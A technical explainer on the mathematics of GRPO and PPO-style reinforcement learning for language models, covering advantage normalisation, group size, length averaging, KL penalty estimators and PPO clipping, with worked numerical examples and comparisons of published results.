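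| Pass rate p | Weight on ∇p, very large group | Weight on ∇p, G = 8 | Chance that all eight rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 0.92 |

The values for 1 − p are the same as for p. Subtracting the mean alone would give a weight of 0.875 in every row of the third column. The reweighting is much milder in small groups. A prompt with p = 0.05 has 2.3 times the weight of a prompt with p = 0.5 in a very large group, but only 1.3 times the weight in a group of eight responses.

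A prompt with a larger weight can still get a smaller update. If a single logit controls the answer, ∇p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.09 for a pass rate of 0.1. Dividing by the large-group standard deviation gives updates of 0.5 and 0.3. The harder prompt still gets the smaller update, but the division raises it from 36% to 60% of the other prompt's update.

Code normally adds a small constant ε to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a large ε brings the objective back towards p, because the denominator then hardly varies between prompts. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives another objective in the same family, roughly the log-odds of success, and averaging the scores of only the correct responses gives a third, roughly log p.

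### Should the division stay?

Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the division by the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO, along with GRPO's division by response length. Bay and Yearick report that Liu's group objected to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives very easy and very hard prompts too much weight compared with medium ones. p is the right objective for maximizing average accuracy on the training prompts.

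Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using pass rates measured over 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. They assumed that ∇p is p(1 − p), as it is for a single logit. In the limit of large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would then account for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. Some of the extra weight goes to problems the model already solves nearly every time, which leave little room for improvement.

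The main argument for keeping the division by σ is that it speeds up progress on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts for 150 steps, with one adjustable logit per prompt and starting pass rates from Big-Math. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But σ is never above 0.5, so the division at least doubles every update, and part of the gap could come from larger steps. The simulated prompts also shared no weights, whereas prompts in a language model share all of them, so emphasizing one prompt can hinder learning on another.

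Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the update independent of the reward's scale. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change the advantages, which is convenient when a reward model's scores are more spread out on some prompts than on others. But the division can magnify noise. Two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1.

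Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transforms to p itself, but they make no recommendation. With a single prompt, maximizing any of them is the same as maximizing p, because they all increase with p. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, they are all maximized when every answer is correct. The choice matters when the model can't solve everything or training stops early. Neither Davis and Recht nor Bay and Yearick trained a language model both with and without the division, so their work explains what the division does but not which version gives a better model. The default training algorithm in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a version of DAPO, still uses the division.

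### Groups whose rewards are all equal

If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no gradient. For rewards of 0 or 1 this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

which is the last column of the table above. It is under 1% for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and 43% for a pass rate of 0.1. A baseline from outside the group, such as Xu and Ding's running success rate, would still give these responses a non-zero advantage.

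Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, all the rewards would be equal in 44% of groups of eight responses and 17% of groups of 64. They say that no group size would produce unequal rewards on 11.2% of the problems, because the model was always right or always wrong on them in 64 attempts. This slightly overstates the limit, because a problem with a 1% pass rate has about a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row. Some of those problems would yield a correct answer with more attempts.

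DAPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal and keeps generating groups for new prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. If 44% of groups were discarded, it would have to generate about 1.8 times as many groups as the batch holds. The discarded share tends to rise during training as the model learns to solve more prompts on every attempt.

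Discarding equal-reward groups doesn't bias the direction of the gradient, provided that the replacements come from freshly drawn prompts. The discarded groups would have contributed zero anyway, so each prompt's average contribution per draw is unchanged. Filling the batch with mixed groups multiplies the whole expected gradient by one over the fraction of groups that are mixed. Redrawing responses to the *same* prompt until their rewards differed would bias the direction, because it would reweight prompts by different amounts. With groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 would get 1.76 times its usual weight, compared with 1.01 times for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5.

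### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, seem to contradict the proof that subtracting the group mean is unbiased up to scale. They compare the group-relative advantage R − R̄ with R − p, the advantage under the exact mean, but only in mixed groups. They find that in these groups the group-relative advantage is too low on average for prompts with pass rates below a half and too high for prompts with pass rates above a half.

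In a mixed group of eight, at least one response is correct, so the baseline R̄ is at least 0.125. If the true pass rate is 0.1, the baseline is too high in every mixed group. Its average over mixed groups is 0.176, which makes the average advantage 0.076 too low.

The same prompt also shows why this doesn't bias the gradient's direction:

| Response (p = 0.1, G = 8) | Exact advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
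|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.168 | −0.0875 |

Both numbers in the last column are seven-eighths of the exact advantage, which is the (G − 1)/G factor again. For correct responses, looking only at mixed groups changes almost nothing, because all eight responses are hardly ever correct at this pass rate. Wrong responses get too large a penalty in mixed groups, which contain only 52% of them. The other 48% are in all-wrong groups and get no penalty, so the two errors cancel.

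So the two results average over different sets of groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the error averages to zero over all groups and that their result covers only mixed groups. Even among mixed groups, a prompt's expected gradient points in the right direction. For hard prompts, the average gradient per group is also larger over mixed groups than over all groups, because the same total is divided among fewer groups.

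One remedy, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall accuracy. If a prompt's group scores below C, the method enlarges the advantages of correct responses and shrinks those of wrong ones. If the group scores above C, the method does the opposite. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. On the hardest MATH500 problems, the smaller model gained 3.4 percentage points.

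Those gains may well be real, but removing a bias from the gradient can't explain them. Davis and Recht's formula covers any advantage that depends only on a response's own reward and on how many of the others are correct. That includes HA-DW when C comes from earlier batches, so on average HA-DW also changes the weights of prompts. With C at 0.5 and mean-centred advantages in groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 gets about 1.3 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5. The improvement looks like evidence for giving hard prompts more weight, which is also the best argument for dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO.

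### How close the group mean comes to the exact mean

A baseline estimated from a few responses is noisy, and Zhou and colleagues calculate how much this noise matters. An average over all pairs in a sample is what statisticians call a U-statistic, and its variance has a known decomposition. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refine the result into an exact formula. For one prompt, the variance of the RLOO estimate is

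c₂/G + c₃/(G(G − 1))

Here c₂ is the variance of a one-response estimate that uses the exact mean reward as its baseline. The second term is the price of estimating that mean from the group, with

c₃ = E[‖S‖²] · Var(R) + ‖∇J‖²

In the two-token example, c₂ is 0.060 and c₃ is 0.45 × 0.24 + 0.24² = 0.1656. The total variance for several group sizes is then:

| Group size | No baseline | RLOO | Exact mean reward |
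|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0822 | 0.1128 | 0.0300 |
| 4 | 0.0411 | 0.0288 | 0.0150 |
| 8 | 0.0206 | 0.0105 | 0.0075 |
| 32 | 0.0051 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |

RLOO is worse than no baseline when the group has two responses, but with 32 it is within 10% of the exact mean. Zhou and colleagues call the version with the exact mean an oracle, since nobody can compute that mean. They prove that the version with the group mean becomes equivalent to the oracle as groups grow. For the gradient estimate, this result requires only that rewards are bounded.

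An experiment tested the group-mean estimate on 500 arithmetic questions, using a model with half a billion parameters in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version with worked examples in the prompt. The estimate had a lower error than plain REINFORCE in every case. Its error was close to the oracle's with eight responses per question and nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64.

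The oracle is a limited standard, though, because it uses only the average reward for the prompt, not the value of each prefix. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless describe it as having access to the true critic. A group's average can't provide the prefix values, however large the group is.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better. This is true only if squared score length is uncorrelated with reward, the condition given earlier for the mean reward to be the best baseline. They defend this condition by citing the success of PPO and similar algorithms, but those algorithms could work well with a baseline that is good but not the best.

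Their results about the final trained policy require further conditions. One is that the gradient is large wherever the policy is far from the best one. With a single logit, the gradient p(1 − p) goes to zero as p goes to zero, which is where the policy has the most room to improve. The condition can then hold only if something keeps the logit within bounds.

### Choosing the group size

Most of the computation goes into generating responses, so a practical question is how to divide a fixed number N of them among prompts. A batch of B prompts with G responses each has N = BG, and the expected squared error of its gradient is

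c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

where c₂ and c₃ are now averages over prompts, and c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from one prompt to another. Larger groups give better baselines but cover fewer prompts. Substituting B = N/G and minimising over G gives

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

Zhou and colleagues had derived the approximate version √(c₃/c₁). They call the best group size universal because it doesn't depend on N or the number of training steps. But it does depend on the model's current weights through c₁ and c₃, and Gong and colleagues found that the best size changed between tasks and during training.

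Gong and colleagues estimated the ratios after 150 training steps, using the weights in the last four of the model's 28 transformer blocks. The tasks were three kinds of synthetic problem, the school-level word problems of GSM8K, and DAPO-Math-17k, a set of harder mathematics problems. The last two columns below apply the error formula to their ratios and compare each group size with the best one:

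| Task | c₃/c₁ | Best group size | Relative error, G = 8 | Relative error, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 5.20 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.2 | 6.3 | 1.01 | 2.34 |
| Prime factorisation | 40.9 | 7.4 | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| GSM8K | 290.9 | 18.1 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507.3 | 23.5 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

On the two real datasets, groups of 8 and groups of 64 give nearly equally accurate gradients. On the synthetic tasks, groups of 64 waste many of the responses. Groups of 8 are within 20% of the lowest error on all five.

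Training results are consistent with such a flat optimum. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step and six group sizes from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest, though most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. With a seven-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, the best group size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 responses and 128 for 4,096. These were single runs, and at the largest budget all six group sizes finished within one percentage point of one another.

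Using the formula during training requires estimating c₃/c₁ from a small pilot sample, which is hard because c₁ is much smaller than the other two quantities. The bias-corrected estimate of c₁ can be negative, in which case a rule based on the formula would pick the largest group size allowed. Gong and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" rule, which estimates the gradient error for each candidate size, adds a multiple of that estimate's standard error, and picks the size with the lowest total. When c₁ is uncertain, the added term is largest for large groups. The pessimistic rule gave more accurate gradients than both simpler estimators in 27 of 30 combinations of pilot sizes.

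They re-estimate the group size at steps 0, 25 and 50, then every 50 steps, which adds 7% to 10% to the training time. With Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics problems, the average accuracy over ten benchmarks was:

| Group size | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40.81 |
| 8 | 43.68 |
| 16 | 44.20 |
| 32 | 41.39 |
| 64 | 44.47 |
| Pessimistic rule | 45.14 |

The adaptive rule came out ahead, but only by 0.67 points over groups of 64. The formula predicts that error varies smoothly with group size and has a single minimum, which is near 24 according to ratios measured on this kind of data with a different model. The predicted errors for groups of 16 and 32 differ by less than 1%, yet groups of 32 did almost three points worse, which suggests that the rule's 0.67-point lead is within the noise. On this evidence, the advantage of the adaptive rule is that it avoids a very poor group size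 without a separate run for each one.

The rule also gives every prompt in a batch the same number of responses. Gong and colleagues suggest varying the number by prompt, because extra responses may add little when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

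## How do length averaging and the KL penalty change what each token receives?

With a group average as the baseline, all tokens in a response share one advantage, but tokens in different responses can get very different weights in the update. Training code combines thousands of token losses into one number, often dividing by length. Many systems also penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This section assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Even then, both the division and the penalty change what a token receives.

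### Three ways to add up token losses

Suppose a batch has N responses, and response i has |y_i| tokens. The loss of one token is ℓ_{i,t} = −A_i · log π_θ(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t}). Three rules are in common use:

- Response average (original GRPO): (1/N) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t ℓ_{i,t}
- Token average (DAPO): Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_{i,t} / Σ_i |y_i|
- Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO): (1/N) Σ_i (1/L) Σ_t ℓ_{i,t}, where L is a fixed number such as the maximum length

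The table compares two wrong responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1, using L = 1,000. It leaves out the factor 1/N, which is the same for both.

| Rule | Each token, short response | Each token, long response | Total, short | Total, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response average | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Token average | −0.00091 | −0.00091 | −0.091 | −0.909 |
| Constant divisor | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 | −1 |

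Under the response average, a token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short one.

REINFORCE adds up the token scores without dividing by length, so the constant divisor keeps the direction of the policy gradient exactly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would still reweight prompts. The token average gives every token in a batch the same weight, so its update is parallel to the one with a constant divisor, but its step size varies because batches with long responses have a larger divisor. Over many batches, this variation introduces a small bias, which shrinks as batch size increases. *DAPO* (2025) takes the average within each prompt's group, which gives less weight to prompts with long responses. The response average changes the direction even within a single prompt.

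Longer responses contribute more to the gradient under the token average, and Lambert warns that this can encourage verbose answers. Longer responses also contribute more to the true policy gradient, yet it favours extra length only where length raises the expected reward.

### What dividing by length rewards

With a fixed baseline b, the response average gives the expected update

E[((R − b)/|y|) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

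This is REINFORCE with (R − b)/|y| as the reward. The baseline no longer cancels, because b/|y| depends on the sampled response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, that as a result the rule favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among wrong ones.

Suppose the model solves a prompt half the time, so b is 0.5, and a response already contains a mistake that makes failure certain. The model can stop at 100 tokens or ramble on to 1,000, each with probability 0.5. The reward is 0 either way, so the true gradient for this choice is zero. Under the response average, the stopping token has a weight of −0.005 if the model stops, and the alternative has a weight of −0.0005 if it continues. The expected update to the logit of stopping is

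0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.005) + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.0005) = −0.0011

so training makes rambling more likely. If success were certain instead, the update would be +0.0011 and training would make stopping more likely.

More generally, let q be the probability of success from a prefix, and suppose the remaining length has no effect on it. The average effective reward for a response of length |y| is (q − b)/|y|. Training lengthens responses where q is below the prompt's average and shortens them where it is above. If the model chose length the same way in both cases, the two effects would cancel. The bias can therefore lengthen responses whose text already makes failure likely without lengthening responses overall.

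*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the effect is "not very significant" in GRPO because correct and wrong responses make roughly balanced contributions to each step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses.

### Do wrong answers get longer in practice?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by response length may explain part of the growth. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong responses from growing longer and kept reasoning performance about the same. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

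*R²PO* (2026) measured a smaller effect on 100 questions from the GSM8K test set. Wrong answers averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at 212. But the two sets of wrong answers may come from different questions. If training fixes errors on easier questions first, the remaining errors will be on harder questions, which tend to need longer answers under any rule.

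*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a form of supervised fine-tuning produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong responses than when it used only correct ones. This fits the argument about wrong responses, but the comparison changed the training data, not the divisor. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends when it switched to the length-unbiased version of GRPO.

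*DAPO* drops the response average because very long samples often contained gibberish or repetition, and the response average penalised each of their tokens too weakly. In its plots, entropy and response length grew more under the response average than under the token average.

The mathematics shows that the response average is biased, and the experiments are consistent with it moderately lengthening wrong answers. It is still uncertain how much of the growth in response length in published training runs comes from this bias. Liu and colleagues also found GRPO's division by response length in every open-source PPO implementation they examined, although PPO's stated objective doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training, where texts fill a context of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless.

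### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

With a KL penalty, training maximises

J(θ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here is the average of log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. This version is the *reverse* KL. The *forward* KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), swaps the policies and averages over responses from the reference. (Some papers use the two names the other way round.)

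The KL penalty matters most when the reward comes from a reward model, because that model learns from responses sampled from policies close to the reference policy. Its scores become less reliable as the trained policy moves away from the reference.

PPO-based training from human feedback puts the penalty into the reward. Each token gets

r_t = −β · (log π_θ(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t))

and the last token also gets R. With β = 0.1, a final reward of 1 and log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, the three rewards are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.95. The reward is now dense, since it no longer arrives only at the end. Adding up the rewards from each token onwards gives 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, and generalised advantage estimation turns the token rewards into advantages. The extra detail concerns distance from the reference, however, and doesn't identify the tokens that made the answer good.

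GRPO adds an estimate of the KL penalty to each token's loss rather than including it in the reward. In the original version, this term is averaged over the tokens in the response, so a token in a 1,000-token response is pulled towards the reference model a tenth as strongly as it would be in a 100-token response, all else being equal.

### What k1, k2 and k3 do when differentiated

An exact KL would need a sum over every response, so training code estimates it from the sampled tokens. At a fixed prefix s, let a be the sampled token and r = π_ref(a | s)/π_θ(a | s). The common estimators, which practitioners know from a blog post by John Schulman, are

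k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of r under the current policy is 1, so k1 and k3 both average to the true KL divergence. k3 is never negative and generally varies less than k1. k2 has the wrong average, though it is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are close.

To see what each does as a loss, write S for the score ∇log π_θ(a | s). Since the reference is frozen, the gradient of −log r is S and the gradient of r is −r · S. Therefore:

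- ∇k1 = S, which averages zero.
- ∇k2 = −log r · S, which averages ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the intended gradient.
- ∇k3 = (1 − r) · S. The S averages zero, which leaves −Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · ∇log π_θ(a | s). This is ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the gradient of the forward KL.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive all three results, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same ones. A correct value can go with a wrong gradient because θ also determines which tokens the model samples. For any estimator k,

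∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · S]

Differentiating k as a loss gives only the first term, while treating k as a constant and putting it into the reward gives only the second.

Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and the current policy gives A a probability of 0.8. The true reverse KL is 0.193, and its derivative with respect to A's logit is 0.222.

| Estimator | Average value | Average slope, used as a loss | Average slope, used in the reward |
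|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

Training moves the policy in the direction opposite to these slopes. When k1 is used as a loss, it adds noise but does not keep the policy close to the reference. When k3 is used in the reward, its slope has the wrong sign here, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference.

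Used as a loss, k3 penalizes the forward KL, which is reasonable but behaves differently from the reverse KL when the policy has nearly stopped using a token. If A's probability rises to 0.99, the forward KL's slope is 0.49 and the reverse KL's is only 0.045. Most of the forward slope comes from rare draws of B, each of which gives a gradient of about −48.5 on B's logit, so the estimate also becomes very noisy.

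The two penalties also lead to different final policies. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the reference is correct 1% of the time, and β is 0.1. By Tang and Munos's formulas, the optimal policy is correct 99.6% of the time under the reverse KL and 90.1% under the forward KL.

Tang and Munos call the effect of k3 incidental. Its r − 1 part is there only to reduce variance, and multiplying that part by any constant leaves the average value unchanged. The same constant multiplies the regularising gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2:

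k3+ = k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3)

where sg again blocks the derivative. This reports an unbiased value and gives the intended gradient at a fixed prefix, but only on-policy.

### Why a loss at fixed prefixes misses later tokens

The KL divergence between whole responses is the expected sum of the token-level divergences along the response. A token affects this sum through the divergence at its own position and through the later prefixes it makes more likely. A loss computed at fixed prefixes covers only the first effect.

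For example, suppose the policy and the reference both choose A or B with probability 0.5 as the first token. Their continuations are identical after A but have a divergence of 0.4 after B. The total divergence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and raising the logit of A would reduce it at a rate of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. But a token-level k2 loss has an expected gradient of zero at the first position, because the two policies agree there.

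The full gradient multiplies each token's score by all the log-ratios from that token onwards:

E[Σ_t (Σ_{j≥t} log(π_θ(y_j | s_j)/π_ref(y_j | s_j))) · ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t)]

Putting k1 into the per-token reward gives this sum because a token's return includes the penalties that come after it. With generalised advantage estimation, a poor critic can still distort it. A token-level k3 loss is harder to interpret because the prefixes come from the trained policy, but the average at each prefix is effectively over the reference policy's tokens. According to Tang and Munos, the result isn't even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

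### Does the wrong KL gradient matter?

The choice between the k2 and k3 gradients matters little if the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and plotted reward against distance from the reference. The two gradients gave similar curves. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, starting far from its target. The k2 gradient reduced the KL, whereas the k3 gradient made little progress. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster still.

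In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using on-policy training, a leave-one-out baseline and four values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at several of these values. With k3 in the reward, it partly or completely collapsed at all four, which makes sense given the sign error in the example above.

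Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with k1 in the reward scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain, relative to its scores with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% and 4%.

However, k1 and k3 can restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β. Shah and colleagues found that the k3 runs stayed closer to the reference in forward KL and kept higher entropy, and that scores fell as β rose. Some of k1's advantage may therefore come from a weaker effective penalty. Comparing the runs at equal distances from the reference, as Tang and Munos did, would help separate the two explanations.

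The ranking may also depend on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained diffusion language models and found that only k2 gave stable and effective learning.

### Do recent recipes keep the penalty?

Many recipes for training models to reason with automatically checked answers omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* drops it because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues add that an answer-checking program, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however much the policy changes, and that removing the reference model saves memory and computation. *UloRL* (2025) and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* also train without the penalty. In a test by Shah and colleagues on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best.

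The case for keeping the KL penalty is stronger when training uses older responses. Shah and colleagues let generation lag up to 20 updates behind training and found that a small penalty, with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, stabilised otherwise unstable runs.

With learned reward models, one can also periodically replace the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round of training reaches its optimum, k rounds have the same effect as one round with β/k. In its experiments, the reward model's score matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β. The theory covers only where training ends, so the path it takes must also matter.

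### How much does the choice of normalisation change accuracy?

*DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B. Switching to the token average raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%. That gain is too small to be strong evidence of better accuracy, and the paper's main arguments for the switch are stability and response length.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran a more controlled test with OLMo-2, a model with one billion parameters, on GSM8K. Every run started from a prompt with three worked examples and used groups of eight responses, 256 responses per step and 80 steps. The reference run used GRPO's response average and standard-deviation division, and scored 52.6% with one random seed. Four variants had two seeds each:

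- a constant divisor in place of the response length
- Dr. GRPO, which also drops the standard-deviation division
- a version that additionally drops the baseline
- a constant divisor with advantages divided by the group's mean reward

The variants' two-seed averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and the two seeds of a single variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Hou concludes that the variants are within seed noise. This is fair for Dr. GRPO, which beat the reference run by 0.3 points with one seed and 1.8 with the other. The averages span four points, more than twice the largest seed gap, so some of the variants may really differ, but three of the four also change the baseline or the scaling of the advantages. The constant divisor alone, which isolates the effect of length, didn't beat the reference run with both seeds.

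The test makes a very large effect on accuracy unlikely in this setting, but it can't rule out a gain of a point or two. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 16 seeds per variant. The short responses also make this an easy setting for the response average. In Hou's longer runs of the standard method, responses averaged about 106 tokens at the start and 126 to 136 after 200 steps, with a limit of 512. Reasoning runs with limits of 16,000 tokens or more allow much larger differences in length, and thousands of steps give a small bias more time to build up. Hou didn't test DAPO's token average, so the experiment can't rank all three rules even at this scale.

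## What does PPO clipping do to each token's gradient?

The formulas so far hold only when the responses come from the policy being updated, which is true only for the first update on each batch. Generating a batch is slow, so most training code makes several updates with each one. PPO corrects for the mismatch by weighting each token. It also stops updating a token once its probability has moved a set distance, upward if the token's advantage is positive or downward if it is negative.

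### Several updates from one batch

Lambert describes two ways the policy being trained comes to differ from the one that wrote the responses. The code may pass over the same batch several times, typically two to four, and he puts the practical limit at about six. It may also split the batch into minibatches and update after each one. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts per batch and updated the policy after every 32 prompts. The eighth update on each batch therefore used responses from a policy seven updates old.

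The token importance ratio measures how far a token's probability has moved:

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / μ(y_t | s_t)

Here μ is the sampling policy, the model as it was when it generated the batch. The code stores each token's log-probability at generation, recomputes it at every update, and exponentiates the difference to get the ratio. A ratio of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely.

In the running two-token example, suppose one update has raised the probability of A at the first position from 0.60 to 0.69. The true slope of J is now 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214. Of the old responses, 60% begin with A, and each contributes its reward of 1 times the new score of 0.31, so plain REINFORCE on the old batch gives an average of 0.60 × 0.31 = 0.186. Multiplying by ρ = 0.69/0.60 = 1.15 corrects the average to 0.214. The ratio accounts for the change in how often the model picks a token at a given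 prefix, but not for the change in how often it reaches that prefix.

The objective with this correction is

L(θ) = E[Σ_t ρ_t · A_t], with y drawn from μ

The gradient of ρ_t is ρ_t · ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t), so each token contributes ρ_t times its advantage times its score. L does not limit how far the policy can move.

### The clipped objective and its four cases

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added the limit:

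L_CLIP(θ) = E[Σ_t min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)]

The clip function returns ρ_t if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearer end of that interval otherwise. When the first term is the smaller, or the two are equal inside the interval, the token's gradient is ρ_t · A_t times its score, as before. When the clipped term is smaller, it is a constant, so the gradient is zero. With ε = 0.2 and advantages of 1 and −1, the cases outside the interval are:

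| Advantage | ρ | ρ · A | Clipped term | Minimum | Token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 × score |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 × score |

In the first and third rows, the token's probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction of its advantage, so PPO gives the token no gradient. In the other two rows, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because of updates to other tokens, and PPO keeps the gradient that corrects it. Without the minimum, clipping would remove that gradient too.

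*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same rule as a mask, in which a token keeps its gradient if A_t(ρ_t − 1) ≤ 0 or |ρ_t − 1| ≤ ε. GRPO computes A_t differently but uses the same mask.

### The first update is plain REINFORCE

At the first update after generation, π_θ and μ are the same model. Every ρ is 1, inside the interval, and each token's gradient is its advantage times its score. This is a REINFORCE step with the advantage in place of the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping can therefore be enabled without taking effect. If the code makes only one update per batch, it never takes effect at all. (This assumes that the generation and training software compute identical probabilities, which they often don't.)

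From the second update onwards, even tokens inside the interval get unequal weights. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) objects that, among tokens with a positive advantage, those whose probability has fallen since sampling get small weights, while those that training has already reinforced get large ones. It proposes weighting these tokens by 1/ρ instead, arguing that ρ acts mainly as a token weight when all tokens in a response share one advantage. But ρ also keeps the estimate correct on old responses. In the example above, the inverted weight gives an average of 0.162, which is further from the true slope of 0.214 than using no weight. Any benefit from inverting ρ would therefore have to come from distributing weight among the tokens more usefully.

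### Why a limit, and why this one leaks

L matches the true objective in value (up to a constant) and in gradient only where π_θ equals μ. Further away it can keep rising while the average reward falls. Earlier work on trust regions, areas around the sampling policy in which the approximation is good enough, led to a lower bound on the true improvement. Qi and colleagues derive a version for language models with rewards at the end of the response:

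J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

L′ is the improvement that the approximation predicts, ξ is the largest absolute reward, T is the maximum length, and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any prefix. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which equals the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others.

The bound shows why staying close helps, but it is too loose to use for setting a limit. With rewards of 0 or 1, a length of 1,000 tokens and D = 0.01, the subtracted term is about 200, although the average reward can't change by more than 1. Getting that term below 0.1 would require D to be under 0.0003. A second bound in the paper grows more slowly with length, but it also becomes vacuous if the policy moves by an average of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens.

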